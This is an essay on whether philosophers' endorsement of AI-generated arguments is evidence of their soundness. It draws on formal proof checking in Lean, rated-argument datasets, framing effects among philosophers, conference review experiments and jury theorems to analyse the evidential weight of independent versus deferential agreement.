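# Independent assessment and deference when philosophers endorse positions proposed by AI

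## Whether philosophers' agreement with an AI validates its position

AI systems now write philosophical arguments, and philosophers sometimes agree with them. That agreement might be evidence that the AI is right about something, but it might equally show that the text reads well or that its readers trust the system. In most fields, one could find out by comparing the AI's answer with the correct one, but in philosophy nobody can look up the answer to a question such as whether free will is compatible with determinism. One proposal is to use philosophers' acceptance as the test instead. Whether that works depends on how they come to accept the AI's position.

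Strohmaier (2026), a philosopher and computer scientist at Cambridge, reports in *AI for Philosophy* that journals receive significant numbers of AI-generated papers, many of them doubtful, and that *Philosophy & Public Affairs* has published an article that its author produced with Anthropic's model Claude. He expects AI systems to drive a good part of the discipline's research and considers formal areas such as decision theory among the most promising. In October 2026 he still knew of no well-documented case of an AI solving a philosophical problem, and it is not obvious what such documentation would look like.

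Graham Clay and Caleb Ontiveros, who left academic philosophy for the software industry, have a practical stake in that question because they have built a prototype of an AI philosophy system called Pensatura. *Building AI That Can Do Philosophy Better Than Us* (Clay 2026) describes its aim as "philosophy on demand", deep and quick enough to guide real decisions. Clay's example is an AI laboratory that must decide how much authority to give a research system that helped design the tests it has to pass. Pensatura uses AI processes to search sources, build arguments, raise objections and assemble an answer, and it saves the results so that later inquiries can extend or attack them. Each saved argument lists its premises and includes an explicit claim about how they support the conclusion. Pensatura also runs formalised arguments through Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks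 each step of a proof. Lean is little help in deciding when the system's philosophy should count as a success, and Clay asks other philosophers to help work that out.

### What Lean can check

Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, defines a formal proof as one checked exhaustively, in practice by a computer, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a formal proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found the proof with Claude, and it runs to 17 million lines of Lean, more than any referee could read. The maintainers of Lean and its mathematical library certified it the next day. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) lists four grounds for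 the certification, none of which required anybody to trust Alpöge, Anthropic or Claude. Experts had vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis, dozens of people had compiled the code, two independent tools had confirmed that the theorem Alpöge proved was that same statement, and several separately written checkers had accepted the proof.

The first of those grounds does require a human reader. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, gives a short formal version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right. It states that for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, with n at least 3, aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ. In Lean the natural numbers include zero, so setting a, b and c to zero refutes it. The code still compiles because a false statement can be written in Lean, though not proved. A valid proof can also prove a different theorem from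 the one intended. Of the roughly 290 results that OpenAI released with Lean code in October 2026, about 38 came with code that does not state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI never said that it did.

Mathematicians also largely agree on which axioms a proof may start from. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, found that the five headline theorems in Alpöge's library depend only on three standard axioms. Philosophers have no such short list, so a machine-checked argument need not persuade them of its conclusion. The best-known example is Kurt Gödel's proof of God's existence. Gödel defined God as a being with every "positive" property and adopted a few axioms about positivity, including that for any property, either it or its negation is positive, but not both, and that necessary existence is positive. In 2013 Benzmüller and Woltzenlogel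 Paleo, in *Formalization, Mechanization and Automation of Gödel's Proof of God's Existence*, used theorem provers to confirm that the axioms in Dana Scott's version are consistent and imply that God necessarily exists. This probably converted few atheists, since a reader who rejects the conclusion can reject an axiom. Benzmüller and Woltzenlogel Paleo themselves wrote that discussing the concepts and axioms "remains a human responsibility".

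Philosophers have continued to debate Gödel's argument, now with AI assistance. His axioms also imply that whatever is the case is necessarily the case, which is known as modal collapse. Two recent commentators, Odifreddi and Gomes, held that collapse occurs in any theory on which the positive properties form an ultrafilter (roughly, a consistent family that contains exactly one of each property and its negation) generated by God. Benzmüller (2026), in *Demodalising Gödel's God?*, answered with a model of two possible worlds and one individual that has this structure but no collapse. He also proved that the collapse results from a further assumption, that a property positive in one world is positive in all the worlds accessible from it. Claude helped him with the formalisation, and every result passed a proof checker. The checked results refute the general claim, but they don't settle whether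 the further assumption belongs to the structure Gödel had in mind, which is now the point of disagreement. *Beyond Natural Language* (2026) reports a similar outcome from a smaller trial, which encoded a debate over whether numbers are particular sets. The checker marked two opposing arguments as contested and picked neither.

Pensatura faces the same limit. Suppose it, or a system like it, produced this argument:

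1. Whoever makes a promise gives the promisee a claim against her.
2. Such a claim lasts until the promiser meets it or the promisee releases her.
3. The dead release nobody.
4. So a promise still open when the promisee dies goes on binding the promiser until she keeps it.

If the argument were tidied a little, Lean would confirm that its conclusion follows from its premises. But Lean can't settle whether the second premise, that claims outlast their holders, is true. Someone might think that a claim lapses once nobody is left to hold it, and Lean can reason from either assumption. Machines can still do part of the philosophical work. Weinberg (2026), in *Those OpenAI Math Results*, points out that philosophers do ask questions with findable answers, such as whether an argument is valid or whether a principle is compatible with a given judgment, and that most of the "solutions" they offer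 are the second halves of if-then claims. "If claims outlast their holders, the dead can hold us to our word" is a result of that sort, and somebody still has to judge whether claims do outlast their holders.

### The argument from agreement

Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026), in *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, have a name for questions like the one about claims and their holders. A conceptual question is one with no accessible ground truth and no agreed method of settling it, on which people can still make progress by weighing arguments. They hold that arguments on such questions are easier to judge than conclusions, and one item in their dataset makes the point nicely. It pretends to derive an "ought" from an "is". Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline; all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true; therefore Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline. The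 argument is valid. One objection says that the first premise already contains an "ought", which is a mistake, since that premise only reports a belief. A better objection finds the hidden "ought" in the second premise. Three expert raters scored the strength of the bad objection between 0 and 0.1 out of 1, and all three gave the good one a full 1. (Claude Opus 4, a model from 2025, gave the bad one 0.9.)

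That is one example, from raters who work together, but it does suggest that careful readers can sometimes tell a good argument from a bad one where nobody can check the conclusion. The case for using philosophers as the test builds on this ability. Call a philosopher's stated acceptance of a position, or of the argument for it, an endorsement. Call it validation when there is evidence that the position or argument is sound beyond the evidence that the AI gave by proposing it. An argument is sound when it is valid and its premises are true. The case then runs:

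1. Competent philosophers endorse the AI's position.
2. A competent philosopher's endorsement is evidence that what she endorses is sound.
3. The philosophers reached their endorsements independently of the source and of one another.
4. So the position is validated.

The first premise seems to concern how many philosophers endorse the AI's position, so it depends on what counts as an endorsement. One philosopher might believe that promises to the dead are binding but think the argument above is a poor reason to believe it. Another might admire the argument but reject its second premise. Counting both as "endorsements of the AI" gives a total that is hard to interpret. Interpreting it also requires knowing whom the organisers asked and how they counted people who read the text but said nothing.

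The second premise requires only that philosophers endorse sound arguments more often than unsound ones. The larger the difference, the stronger the evidence an endorsement provides. But a competent philosopher may not use that competence when reading a particular argument. If a logician only skims a proof before approving it, the approval is weak evidence that the proof is correct.

The third premise contains two separate conditions. An independent assessment is a judgement that someone reaches by checking the argument herself, without relying on who proposed it or who else accepts it. Deference is accepting a position because of its source rather than because one has checked the reasons. Five philosophers working in separate rooms are independent of one another, but if each has heard that a celebrated system wrote the text, they may all be deferring to it. Even philosophers who do not know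 who wrote the text may defer to the most senior among them if they discuss it together.

The conclusion is only that a validated position has more support than the AI's own assertion gives it, though the difference may be small or large. If the third premise fails, the position keeps the support it had when the AI proposed it, but the endorsements add less than their number suggests, and possibly nothing.

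### Four readers who say "I accept it"

Suppose four philosophers receive the argument about promises to the dead in a well-written essay of about 3,000 words. A week later, each answers a one-line questionnaire with "I accept it".

Anna tested the second premise. She first considered debts, which survive the creditor, but saw that they don't give the essay's argument enough support, because an heir takes over the claim and somebody living still holds it. She then considered a promise to visit a friend every Sunday, which seems to end when the friend dies, and decided that death makes the promise impossible to keep but does not release anyone from it. She looked for a promise that could still be kept and yet plainly lapses, found none, and accepted the argument.

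The essay opens with a son at his father's bedside, and Bernard was convinced by the third page. He could not have stated its second premise that evening if asked.

Carla knew which company's model wrote the essay. She also knew that a mathematician had used a model from the same company to prove the Riemann hypothesis, and she reasoned that such a capable system was unlikely to make a mistake in four lines. Her reasoning had some merit, but it applied a reputation earned in mathematics, where machines check every line, to a philosophical argument whose crucial line nobody had checked.

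David heard at a conference that Anna accepted the argument, along with two other people he respects, and he had a deadline.

The questionnaire records four endorsements, but telling them apart requires asking what would have changed each answer. Anna would have answered differently if the argument had a flaw, at least if she was good enough to find it. Bernard might not have endorsed the position if the essay had been clumsily written. Carla would have hesitated if an undergraduate had written the same essay, and David would have rejected the position if his colleagues had. Only Anna's answer depends directly on whether the argument works, though David's depends on it indirectly through hers.

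Real readers will fit these descriptions less neatly. Someone may check two premises and take the third on trust, or may check everything but with less suspicion because she already finds the prose persuasive. None of the four has to be dishonest, or even know which description fits. Bernard, for example, may sincerely believe that he weighed the reasons.

### Whether it matters who wrote it

Some philosophers would say that the source of an argument is irrelevant, because an argument is good or bad whoever wrote it. Others, including Dan Kaufman, think the author matters a great deal. In *Some skepticism about AI enthusiasm among philosophers*, Kaufman criticizes colleagues who ask whether anyone would care how a cure for cancer was discovered, so long as it worked. He replies that philosophy is closer to literature than to medicine. In his view, it expresses the history and voice of the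 person doing it, and on subjects such as beauty and obligation it draws on human feelings that software lacks, so "it is crucial where one's ideas come from".

In the replies to Kaufman, one reader ran another commenter's contribution through an AI detector, which classified it as entirely machine-written. The commenter answered that this result, if correct, would show something about how the text was produced, but not that any sentence was false or that any inference failed.

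The commenter is surely right that the argument about promises is no more or less sound for having come from Claude. But Kaufman is mostly talking about what makes philosophy worth doing, and one could agree with all of that and still accept the argument. His remark about feelings does bear on validation. If the second premise rests on a sense of what we owe the dead, and the system that wrote the essay has no such sense, then the essay can only pass on what other people have felt. The reader has to consult her own sense of what we owe the dead, as Anna did and Carla did not. A reader who has not checked the argument, or cannot check all of it, can judge it only by who wrote it and who else accepts it, so the author matters to her even if she cares only about truth.

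Philosophers' attitudes to AI as a source of arguments may be shifting. *A Failure of Expectation Calibration* (Weinberg, 2026) describes a three-year study in which 16 philosophy scholars assessed anonymised philosophical responses and discussed their views of generative AI. As the scholars came to recognise AI's formal competence, they also drew a sharper boundary around what they counted as genuinely philosophical thinking. The sample is small, so the finding is suggestive at best, but it fits the possibility that a philosopher could find nothing wrong with an AI's argument and still decline to endorse it as philosophy. In that case, her refusal would also be weak evidence about whether the argument is sound.

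Another of Kaufman's arguments against the test would apply even if no AI were involved. He says that philosophers have disagreed about every significant question for millennia and that theories return after their supposed refutations, citing functionalism in the philosophy of mind. Commenters disputed both the example and the general claim. Several said functionalism never went away. One called the persistent disagreement a selection effect, because questions that were answered, such as whether matter is made of atoms, left philosophy for the sciences. Another guessed that specialists agree on many conditional claims, which are the claims machines check best. Where the disagreement is real, however, competent people have endorsed incompatible positions after examining the arguments carefully, which means that many competent endorsements were of false positions. An endorsement as careful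 as Anna's can still be evidence, but its strength depends on how much more often readers like her accept a sound argument than an unsound one.

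## What one philosopher's endorsement is evidence of

Anna's endorsement is worth something only if readers like her endorse sound arguments more often than unsound ones. Her discriminating power is the ratio of the two rates:

discriminating power = P(endorse | sound) / P(endorse | unsound)

The vertical bar means "given that the argument is". Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability on new evidence, shows what the ratio does. The rule is simplest in odds, the chance that the argument is sound divided by the chance that it isn't:

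odds after endorsement = odds before × discriminating power

Suppose, with invented figures, that a reviewer endorses 70% of sound arguments and 35% of unsound ones, so that her ratio is 2, and that 20 of every 100 arguments from some AI system are sound. She endorses 14 of the 20 sound arguments and 28 of the 80 unsound ones, so a third of her 42 endorsements go to sound arguments. Her endorsement therefore raises the chance that an argument is sound from 20% to 33%, which doubles the odds from 1:4 to 1:2. This is real validation, because the 20% already takes into account that the AI proposed the argument, but the argument is still probably unsound.

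The philosopher's refusals are about as informative as her endorsements. She declines to endorse 6 sound arguments and 52 unsound ones, so a refusal lowers the chance that an argument is sound from 20% to about 10%. Organisers who collect only endorsements lose this information.

One can't work out any of this from how often she endorses arguments. A reviewer who ignored the text and endorsed 42% of arguments at random would have the same overall rate, but her endorsements would be worthless as evidence. A high rate doesn't make endorsement better evidence either. If 90% of philosophers endorse an argument, but 90% also endorse unsound arguments of the same kind, the ratio is 1 and the odds don't change. A severe critic who endorses 10% of sound arguments and 1% of unsound ones has a ratio of 10, so her endorsement would raise the probability that the same argument is sound from 20% to 71%.

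The ratio is hard to estimate for professional philosophers reading AI-written arguments, because measuring it directly would require a set of arguments already known to be sound or unsound. But there is indirect evidence on whether careful readers agree about an argument's merits and whether their verdicts change for reasons unrelated to merit.

### Judging arguments instead of conclusions

Cooper and colleagues rated critiques of philosophical positions because they think arguments are easier to judge than conclusions. They did nearly all of the work themselves. Their example is utilitarianism, roughly the theory that we should do whatever produces the most welfare. It is very hard to say whether the theory is true. But suppose Alice proposes it and Bob objects that it breaks down when amounts of welfare are infinite. Utilitarians and their opponents can agree that his objection is sensible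 if Alice has not dealt with it, and nearly irrelevant if she has limited her theory to finite cases. Cooper and colleagues concede that their claim about arguments is hard to justify in theory, but they point to philosophy's record, in which few of the big debates have ended but both sides often recognise the same arguments as important.

The first release of the dataset contained 951 critiques of 442 position texts, on topics including decision theory, ethics, the philosophy of mind, AI safety and politics. Language models wrote about half of the critiques. Six people produced 1,458 ratings. Emery Cooper produced 946 of these, so she rated nearly all the critiques, while the others rated samples. Rating a short text and its critique took 5 to 15 minutes.

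Each rating consists of seven scores between 0 and 1. Centrality is how much the position would be weakened if the claims under attack were false, and strength is how far the critique refutes those claims. Their product estimates the fraction of a believer's confidence that the critique should remove. Correctness is the share of the critique that is true, though a critique can be entirely true and still not weaken the position. Raters also scored clarity, "dead weight" (filler), whether the critique kept to a single issue, and its overall quality. Appeals to authority get a strength score of 0, so "Most philosophers think dualism is false" scores 0 as a critique of dualism. A rater who follows the rubric therefore has to do what Anna did rather than what David did.

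Raters gave their first scores without seeing anyone else's. When two of them differed widely, they discussed it, and a rater who had overlooked something could add a revised score alongside the original. Cooper and colleagues measured disagreement as a weighted average of the gaps between two people's scores, with half the weight on the overall score and zero meaning perfect agreement. On the 209 critiques that Cooper and Caspar Oesterheld both rated, his scores were 0.139 away from her first ones. The gaps for the two other main raters were 0.151 and 0.159. GPT-5, the best model they tested in 2025, was between 0.20 and 0.21 away on the same sets. The experts therefore agreed with Cooper more closely than the best model of the time, though a gap of 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1 is not tiny.

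They also tested how well ratings before discussion predict ratings after it. Four raters scored the same 52 critiques, and two more scored part of the set. The group then met twice, for seven or eight hours in total, under instructions to change a score only for a reason about the argument itself, not because others disagreed. Before discussion, each rater's scores differed from the group's final average by between 0.081 and 0.127. Afterwards, the range was 0.058 to 0.069. Some of that closeness is automatic, because each rater's final scores are part of the average. Rechecking scores alone may have helped more than discussion. Cooper's first scores differed from the final average by 0.123, and this fell to 0.077 when she rechecked them before seeing any other rater's scores. She could consult language models' judgements while rechecking, but thought they helped much less than the second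 look did. Anyone running a panel could ask each philosopher to reassess the argument a week later.

The discussion reduced nearly all the large disagreements to 0.3 or less. In one case, raters who held opposite views on whether a critique's conclusion was true still agreed closely on how strong the critique was, as the thesis predicts. Three large disagreements remained. One concerned the position that poverty does not reduce a person's freedom, because only interference by other people does. According to the critique, it is odd to call someone unfree to walk if her government removed her legs at birth, but not if she was born without them. The overall scores ranged from 0.35 to 0.78, which the raters attributed to how compelling they found this comparison. Another disagreement concerned a proposal for compulsory ethnic mixing in housing. The critique was that people have a right to choose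 where they live, and the raters could not agree on how far anyone making the proposal would already have taken that into account.

The dataset has since grown to 1,461 critiques and 2,140 ratings, as Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026) report in *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index*. They estimate that a model with flawless judgement would score only about 85 out of 100, because the human ratings are noisy. According to the research group Epoch AI, the score is the correlation between a model's overall ratings and the experts' average, multiplied by 100. The ceiling is therefore a correlation of about 0.85, which is high for judgements about philosophy.

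However, the raters' agreement alone does not show how well they can tell better critiques from worse ones. They work together and may share a taste in arguments, and Cooper and colleagues acknowledge that other raters might have produced different results. Bad critiques were also common (the average overall score was only a little above 0.3), and these are easy to agree on.

Still, if the thesis is even roughly right, the organisers should have sent out the argument about promises to the dead with the best-known objections to it and asked narrow questions, instead of using a one-line questionnaire. Does the case of the creditor's heir support the premise that claims outlast their holders? Does that premise survive the objection that a claim lapses once nobody is left to hold it? Two philosophers' answers to such questions are easier to compare than two reports of "I accept it", and the organisers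 can see which step led a philosopher to reject the argument. But the answers can't be added up to show that the argument is sound, because it may fail to an objection that nobody listed even if every listed objection fails. And if the argument rests on a bare intuition about what we owe the dead, the panel is in the same position as the raters who argued about the missing legs.

### Order and framing effects in philosophers

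In experiments, philosophers have done worst on intuitions about cases. In a 2012 study by the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel and the psychologist Fiery Cushman, philosophers and other academics judged pairs of moral cases in one order or the other. One pair came from the trolley problem, where a bystander can save five people from a runaway trolley either by diverting it onto a track where it will kill one person or by pushing one person into its path. People who read about the push before the diversion were more likely to judge the two acts alike. The order of the cases shifted philosophers' verdicts at least as much as other people's.

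It also seemed to shift philosophers' views of a general principle, the doctrine of the double effect, according to which harming someone as a means is worse than harming someone as a side effect. The results for other principles were mixed, and Schwitzgebel and Cushman called this evidence tentative. If it holds up, it is the more worrying result for a panel, because the philosophers would be endorsing general principles of this kind.

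Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015), in *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, then tried to make the effect go away. They recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other fields. The participants judged trolley cases and scenarios like those made famous by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. In one, a disease will kill 800 people unless somebody acts. One programme saves 200 of them for certain, and the other has a one-in-four chance of saving everybody. Some participants read how many people each programme would save and others read how many would die, although the programmes were the same. People generally prefer the certain option when they read about lives saved and the gamble when they read about deaths.

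Half of the participants were asked to consider arguments on both sides and other ways of describing each case, and had to wait 15 seconds before answering, but this made no difference. Philosophers showed substantial order and framing effects, no smaller than those of the other academics. The effects were also no smaller among people who already knew the problems, who said their opinions had been stable beforehand, or who claimed expertise on the issues in question.

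Suppose that putting the most sympathetic example first adds 15 points to both of the imagined reviewer's rates, raising them from 70% and 35% to 85% and 50%. She now endorses more arguments, but the ratio of her rates drops from 2 to 1.7. If the least helpful order takes 15 points off each rate instead, the ratio rises to 2.75. So an endorsement is weaker evidence when whoever wrote the essay could choose the order of the examples, as essay writers always can.

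A defender of philosophers could reply that a verdict on a trolley case is not an assessment of an argument, and that fifteen seconds allows little reflection. Schwitzgebel and Cushman themselves cite some evidence that supports this reply. Philosophers do unusually well on the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of short mathematical problems with tempting wrong answers. A 1991 study found that philosophy graduate students were much better at evaluating arguments and evidence than comparison groups that included schoolteachers. Perhaps training makes philosophers better at checking arguments without making their intuitions about cases more stable.

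Anna's reading of the argument about promises required her both to check its reasoning and to judge a case. She checked the reasoning when she noticed that debts don't support the premise, and she judged a case when she decided that a friend's death doesn't release anyone from the promised Sunday visits. She had just considered debts, which do survive the creditor, and she might have judged the visits differently if she had considered them first.

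### When two committees judge the same paper

A more direct way to find out how much a verdict depends on who gives it is to have two groups judge the same work. NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, did this in 2014 with a tenth of its submissions. *Revisiting the Revisit of the 2014 NeurIPS Experiment* (Lawrence, 2024) gives the results for 166 papers. Both committees accepted 22 of them and both rejected 101. They split on the other 43, so each committee rejected about half of the papers the other accepted.

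The conference, by then about five times bigger, repeated the experiment in 2021 with 882 papers. Beygelzimer and colleagues (2023), in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field Has Grown?*, found that the committees disagreed on 23% of the papers, whereas random decisions would have produced disagreement on about 35%. Again, roughly half of the accepted papers would have changed if the conference had rerun the review process.

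The 2014 figures allow a rough comparison with the imagined reviewer. Of the 44 papers that one committee accepted, the other accepted 22, or 50%. Of the 122 that it rejected, the other accepted 21, or 17%. Acceptance by one committee therefore made acceptance by the other about 2.9 times as likely as rejection did. If the committees made unrelated mistakes, each must have accepted good papers at more than 2.9 times the rate it accepted bad ones, because the other committee's decisions were an unreliable measure of quality. If they followed the same fashions, the ratio could have been lower. The imagined reviewer's ratio of 2 is poor by comparison. Two reviewers like her, working separately, would disagree on 45% of arguments, compared with 49% by chance.

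But a committee pools the views of several people. The NeurIPS reviewers also assessed originality and significance as well as correctness, so a committee could reject a paper in which it found no error. Some of the disagreement must have been about which papers were interesting. Members of a philosophy panel would disagree for the same reason if its organisers asked whether an AI's essay was good philosophy.

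### What the reviewer accepted

"I endorse this argument" can mean that its conclusion follows from its premises, that it is a good piece of work, or that its conclusion is true. The value of the endorsement depends a great deal on which the philosopher meant.

Suppose that 56 of the 80 unsound arguments are valid but have a false premise. The 20 sound arguments are all valid by definition. A perfect logician who endorses every valid argument and nothing else will endorse 76, of which 20, or 26%, are sound. Her endorsement therefore raises the chance that an argument is sound only from 20% to 26%. If the AI system had already used Lean to discard its invalid arguments, her endorsement would add nothing.

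Praise for quality is harder to interpret, because a philosopher can admire an ingenious argument that she is sure is wrong. Her standards may also change, as the scholars' standards did in the three-year study that Weinberg describes. A reviewer who grows stricter about what counts as philosophy may endorse fewer arguments, both sound and unsound, and a ratio of the two measured in the first year may not hold in the third.

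The easiest question to ask a philosopher is whether she accepts the conclusion, but her answer may be the least informative. On one theory of rights, having a claim means being able to enforce or waive it, which the dead cannot do. A philosopher who holds this theory will reject the argument about promises as soon as she reads that claims outlast their holders. Another, who thinks that claims protect people's interests and that the dead still have some, may accept it just as quickly. Anyone who knew their views could have predicted both answers before the AI wrote the essay, so neither is much evidence about it. Personality can have a similar influence. Schulz, Cokely and Feltz (2011), in *Persistent bias in expert judgments about free will and moral responsibility*, found that personality was linked to judgments about free will even among experts in that debate.

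A partial remedy is to ask each philosopher what she thinks of the conclusion before she reads the argument. If someone who denied that promises bind us to the dead changes her mind after reading the essay, the essay has at least had an effect on her. Her change of mind supports the argument only if the reasons persuaded her, and not the bedside scene that won over Bernard. Someone who already accepted the conclusion can also provide useful evidence by reporting that the argument fails, since she had no motive to find fault with it.

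### Scoring soundness without an answer key

An obvious objection to these calculations is that we can't measure how often a reviewer endorses sound arguments without knowing which arguments are sound, and nobody knows this for conceptual questions. If experts decide, we measure only agreement with those experts, and a philosopher who sees a real flaw that they all missed will look like a bad reviewer.

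For arguments with contested premises I can see no complete answer to this, and the figures of 70% and 35% must stay imaginary there.

But some arguments have flaws that people can recognise whatever they think of the conclusion. Suppose the essay had argued that a will binds people after a death, that a promise is an act of will, and that promises therefore bind people after a death. Even someone who thinks we owe the dead a great deal should reject that argument. In a more realistic example from Cooper and colleagues' rubric, a position text states that an AI agent with perfect memory is potentially dangerous, and a critic replies that perfect memory doesn't necessarily make an agent dangerous. Someone who thinks AI agents are harmless can still see that the reply doesn't contradict the position.

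Organisers can slip arguments like these in among the real ones to estimate how often a reviewer endorses unsound arguments. That rate is the denominator of her ratio, so it limits how high the ratio can be. If she endorses 35% of the flawed arguments, her ratio can't exceed 100 divided by 35, or about 2.9, even if she endorses every sound one. Her endorsement can then raise an argument's chance of being sound from 20% to at most 42%.

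The true limit is probably lower. Flaws that everyone can agree on tend to be easy to find, and a reviewer who catches the equivocation on "will" every time may still miss a false premise about claims, especially one she has long believed.

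## Independence and the counting of agreement

Suppose ten philosophers read the argument about promises to the dead. Eight endorse it and two refuse. Each of them resembles the imagined reviewer, who endorses 70% of sound arguments and 35% of unsound ones. An endorsement then doubles the odds that the argument is sound, and a refusal multiplies them by 0.30/0.65, or a little under a half. If it is legitimate to multiply all ten verdicts together, the panel's combined ratio is

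2⁸ × (0.30/0.65)² ≈ 55

That would raise the chance that the argument is sound from 20% to 93%, even though the ten philosophers are rather poor reviewers. But the multiplication is legitimate only if they reached their verdicts independently of one another, which is the third premise of the argument from agreement.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

The hope that many mediocre judges can together judge well rests on a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and philosopher, published in 1785. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) gives the modern version. The theorem assumes that a group decides by majority vote between two options, one of which is correct, and that every voter has the same chance of being right, which is more than one half. It also assumes that each voter's chance of being right does not depend on whether the others are right.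 Under these assumptions, a larger group (of odd size, to avoid ties) is more likely to be right than a smaller one, and its chance of being right approaches certainty as it grows. If each voter is right 60% of the time, a majority vote is right about 75% of the time in a group of 11 and about 98% in a group of 101.

The imagined reviewers are competent in Condorcet's sense, since they judge most sound arguments and most unsound ones correctly. The severe critic, whose rates were 10% and 1%, is not, because she is wrong about nine sound arguments in ten. A panel of such critics that voted by majority would reject almost everything. Yet if just three critics out of ten independently endorsed an argument, their combined ratio would be over 500, compared with 55 from eight ordinary reviewers. So organisers should ask how much likelier the pattern of verdicts would be if the argument were sound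 than if it were unsound, rather than simply look for a majority.

Condorcet's theorem also assumes that the question has a correct answer. In their handbook chapter *Jury Theorems*, Dietrich and Spiekermann call the existence of an objectively correct option the main metaphysical assumption behind all such theorems. The theorem can apply even if nobody can look the answer up. But someone who thinks there is no fact about whether a claim outlasts its holder can't use the theorem to treat agreement among philosophers as evidence, however many agree.

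### Why separate rooms are not enough

Putting reviewers in separate rooms and keeping their answers secret gives causal independence, which means that no reviewer's verdict influences another's. But this doesn't make the verdicts independent in the sense the multiplication needs, because the same things can still have influenced the reviewers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists shared evidence, shared concepts and methods, and even the noise or heat in which people make their judgements. Such common causes usually push people in the same direction.

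Some correlation between verdicts is harmless, however. Competent reviewers should agree to some extent because they are all responding to whether the argument is any good. If a fifth of arguments are sound, the verdicts of two of the imagined reviewers will be correlated at about 0.08 even if their mistakes are unrelated (0 means no relation and 1 means the verdicts always match). The multiplication requires only conditional independence, which means that among sound arguments, and likewise among unsound ones, one reviewer's verdict doesn't change the probability of another's. If Anna endorses an unsound argument, the next reviewer's chance of endorsing it must still be 35%.

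Reviewers who have never met can still fail this condition badly. Suppose that half of the AI system's unsound arguments have flaws so well hidden that reviewers endorse them 70% of the time, as often as sound ones, and the other half have flaws so plain that nobody endorses them. Each reviewer still endorses 70% of sound arguments and 35% of unsound ones overall, so her individual record looks the same as before. Now suppose the panel splits eight to two in favor of an argument. The argument can't have a plain flaw, or nobody would have endorsed it. The split is equally likely whether the argument is sound or has a hidden flaw, but only half of unsound arguments have hidden flaws, so the split is twice as likely for a sound argument as for an unsound one. The panel's ratio is therefore 2, not 55, and the chance that the argument is sound rises to 33%, the same as after a single endorsement.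 If 800 philosophers out of 1,000 endorsed the argument, the ratio would still be 2.

Holding more of the facts fixed can restore conditional independence. Given that the flaw is hidden, the reviewers' verdicts are independent, but each reviewer is also wrong 70% of the time, so a larger panel is more likely to reach the wrong majority verdict. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this the fundamental tension between independence and competence. To make independence plausible, we have to account for everything that influences the voters jointly, and some of those influences will mislead voters into doing worse than chance.

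Dietrich and Spiekermann respond by weakening the competence condition. Their revised theorem allows voters to be worse than chance sometimes, provided that they are better than chance by any given margin at least as often as they are worse by it. Larger groups are still more reliable than smaller ones, but not infallible. Suppose reviewers are right 70% of the time on four-fifths of questions and 30% of the time on the remaining fifth, where something misleads them all. One reviewer is right 62% of the time. A majority of 11 is right about 75% of the time, and no panel, however large, exceeds 80%. This picture is much more believable for philosophy than Condorcet's, since many large majorities in its history have turned out to share a mistake.

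### The effective number of reviewers

Most panels presumably lie somewhere between ten separate judgements and one judgement repeated ten times. A formula that survey statisticians use for people sampled from the same household or school gives a rough idea of where. Count each endorsement as 1 and each refusal as 0, and take the average across the panel. If the reviewers are conditionally independent, the variance of that average, meaning how much it moves around by luck, is the variance of one verdict divided by n, the number of reviewers. If every pair of verdicts has the same correlation ρ (the Greek letter rho), the variance is larger by a factor of 1 + (n − 1)ρ. A panel of n correlated reviewers thus gives an average as steady as that of a smaller, independent panel with

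effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

members. With ten reviewers and a correlation of 0.3, this is 10/3.7, or about 2.7. Recruiting more people from the same pool hardly helps. A hundred reviewers are worth 3.3, and no number of them is ever worth more than 1/ρ, which is just over 3.3.

If the panel of ten counts as 2.7 reviewers, 80% of whom endorsed the argument, its ratio drops from 55 to about 3, and the chance that the argument is sound rises from 20% to about 42% instead of 93%. This is only an approximation, because the formula describes how much an average varies. Two panels with the same correlation can have different ratios, depending on whether their members share mistakes about sound arguments or about unsound ones, as they did with the hidden flaws.

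The correlation of 0.3 is invented, and the real figure is hard to find. It has to be the correlation between reviewers' verdicts on arguments that are all sound or all unsound. The published results imply a correlation of about 0.33 between the decisions of the two NeurIPS committees in 2014, but nobody knows how much of that came from the papers' quality and how much from tastes the committees shared. For a philosophy panel, organisers could give reviewers arguments with known flaws and measure how often they miss the same ones. If Anna and Bernard both miss the same third of the flaws, the second reader catches nothing that the first missed.

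### Whether followers count

David endorsed the argument because Anna and two other people had. Philosophers disagree about whether someone like him should count at all.

Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asks whether a layperson choosing between disagreeing experts should side with the larger number. He imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes, and calls such a follower a "non-discriminating reflector". If the guru accepts a claim, the probability that the follower accepts it is 1 whether the claim is true or false, so anyone who already knows the guru's opinion learns nothing more about the claim from the follower's. Goldman doesn't require complete independence. A follower's agreement counts as some evidence if he is at least somewhat more likely to agree with the guru when the guru is right than when the guru is wrong.

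If David would have repeated any answer of Anna's, then by Goldman's test he adds nothing to her endorsement. (Organisers who had never heard from Anna would learn something from David, because he would be passing on her verdict.)

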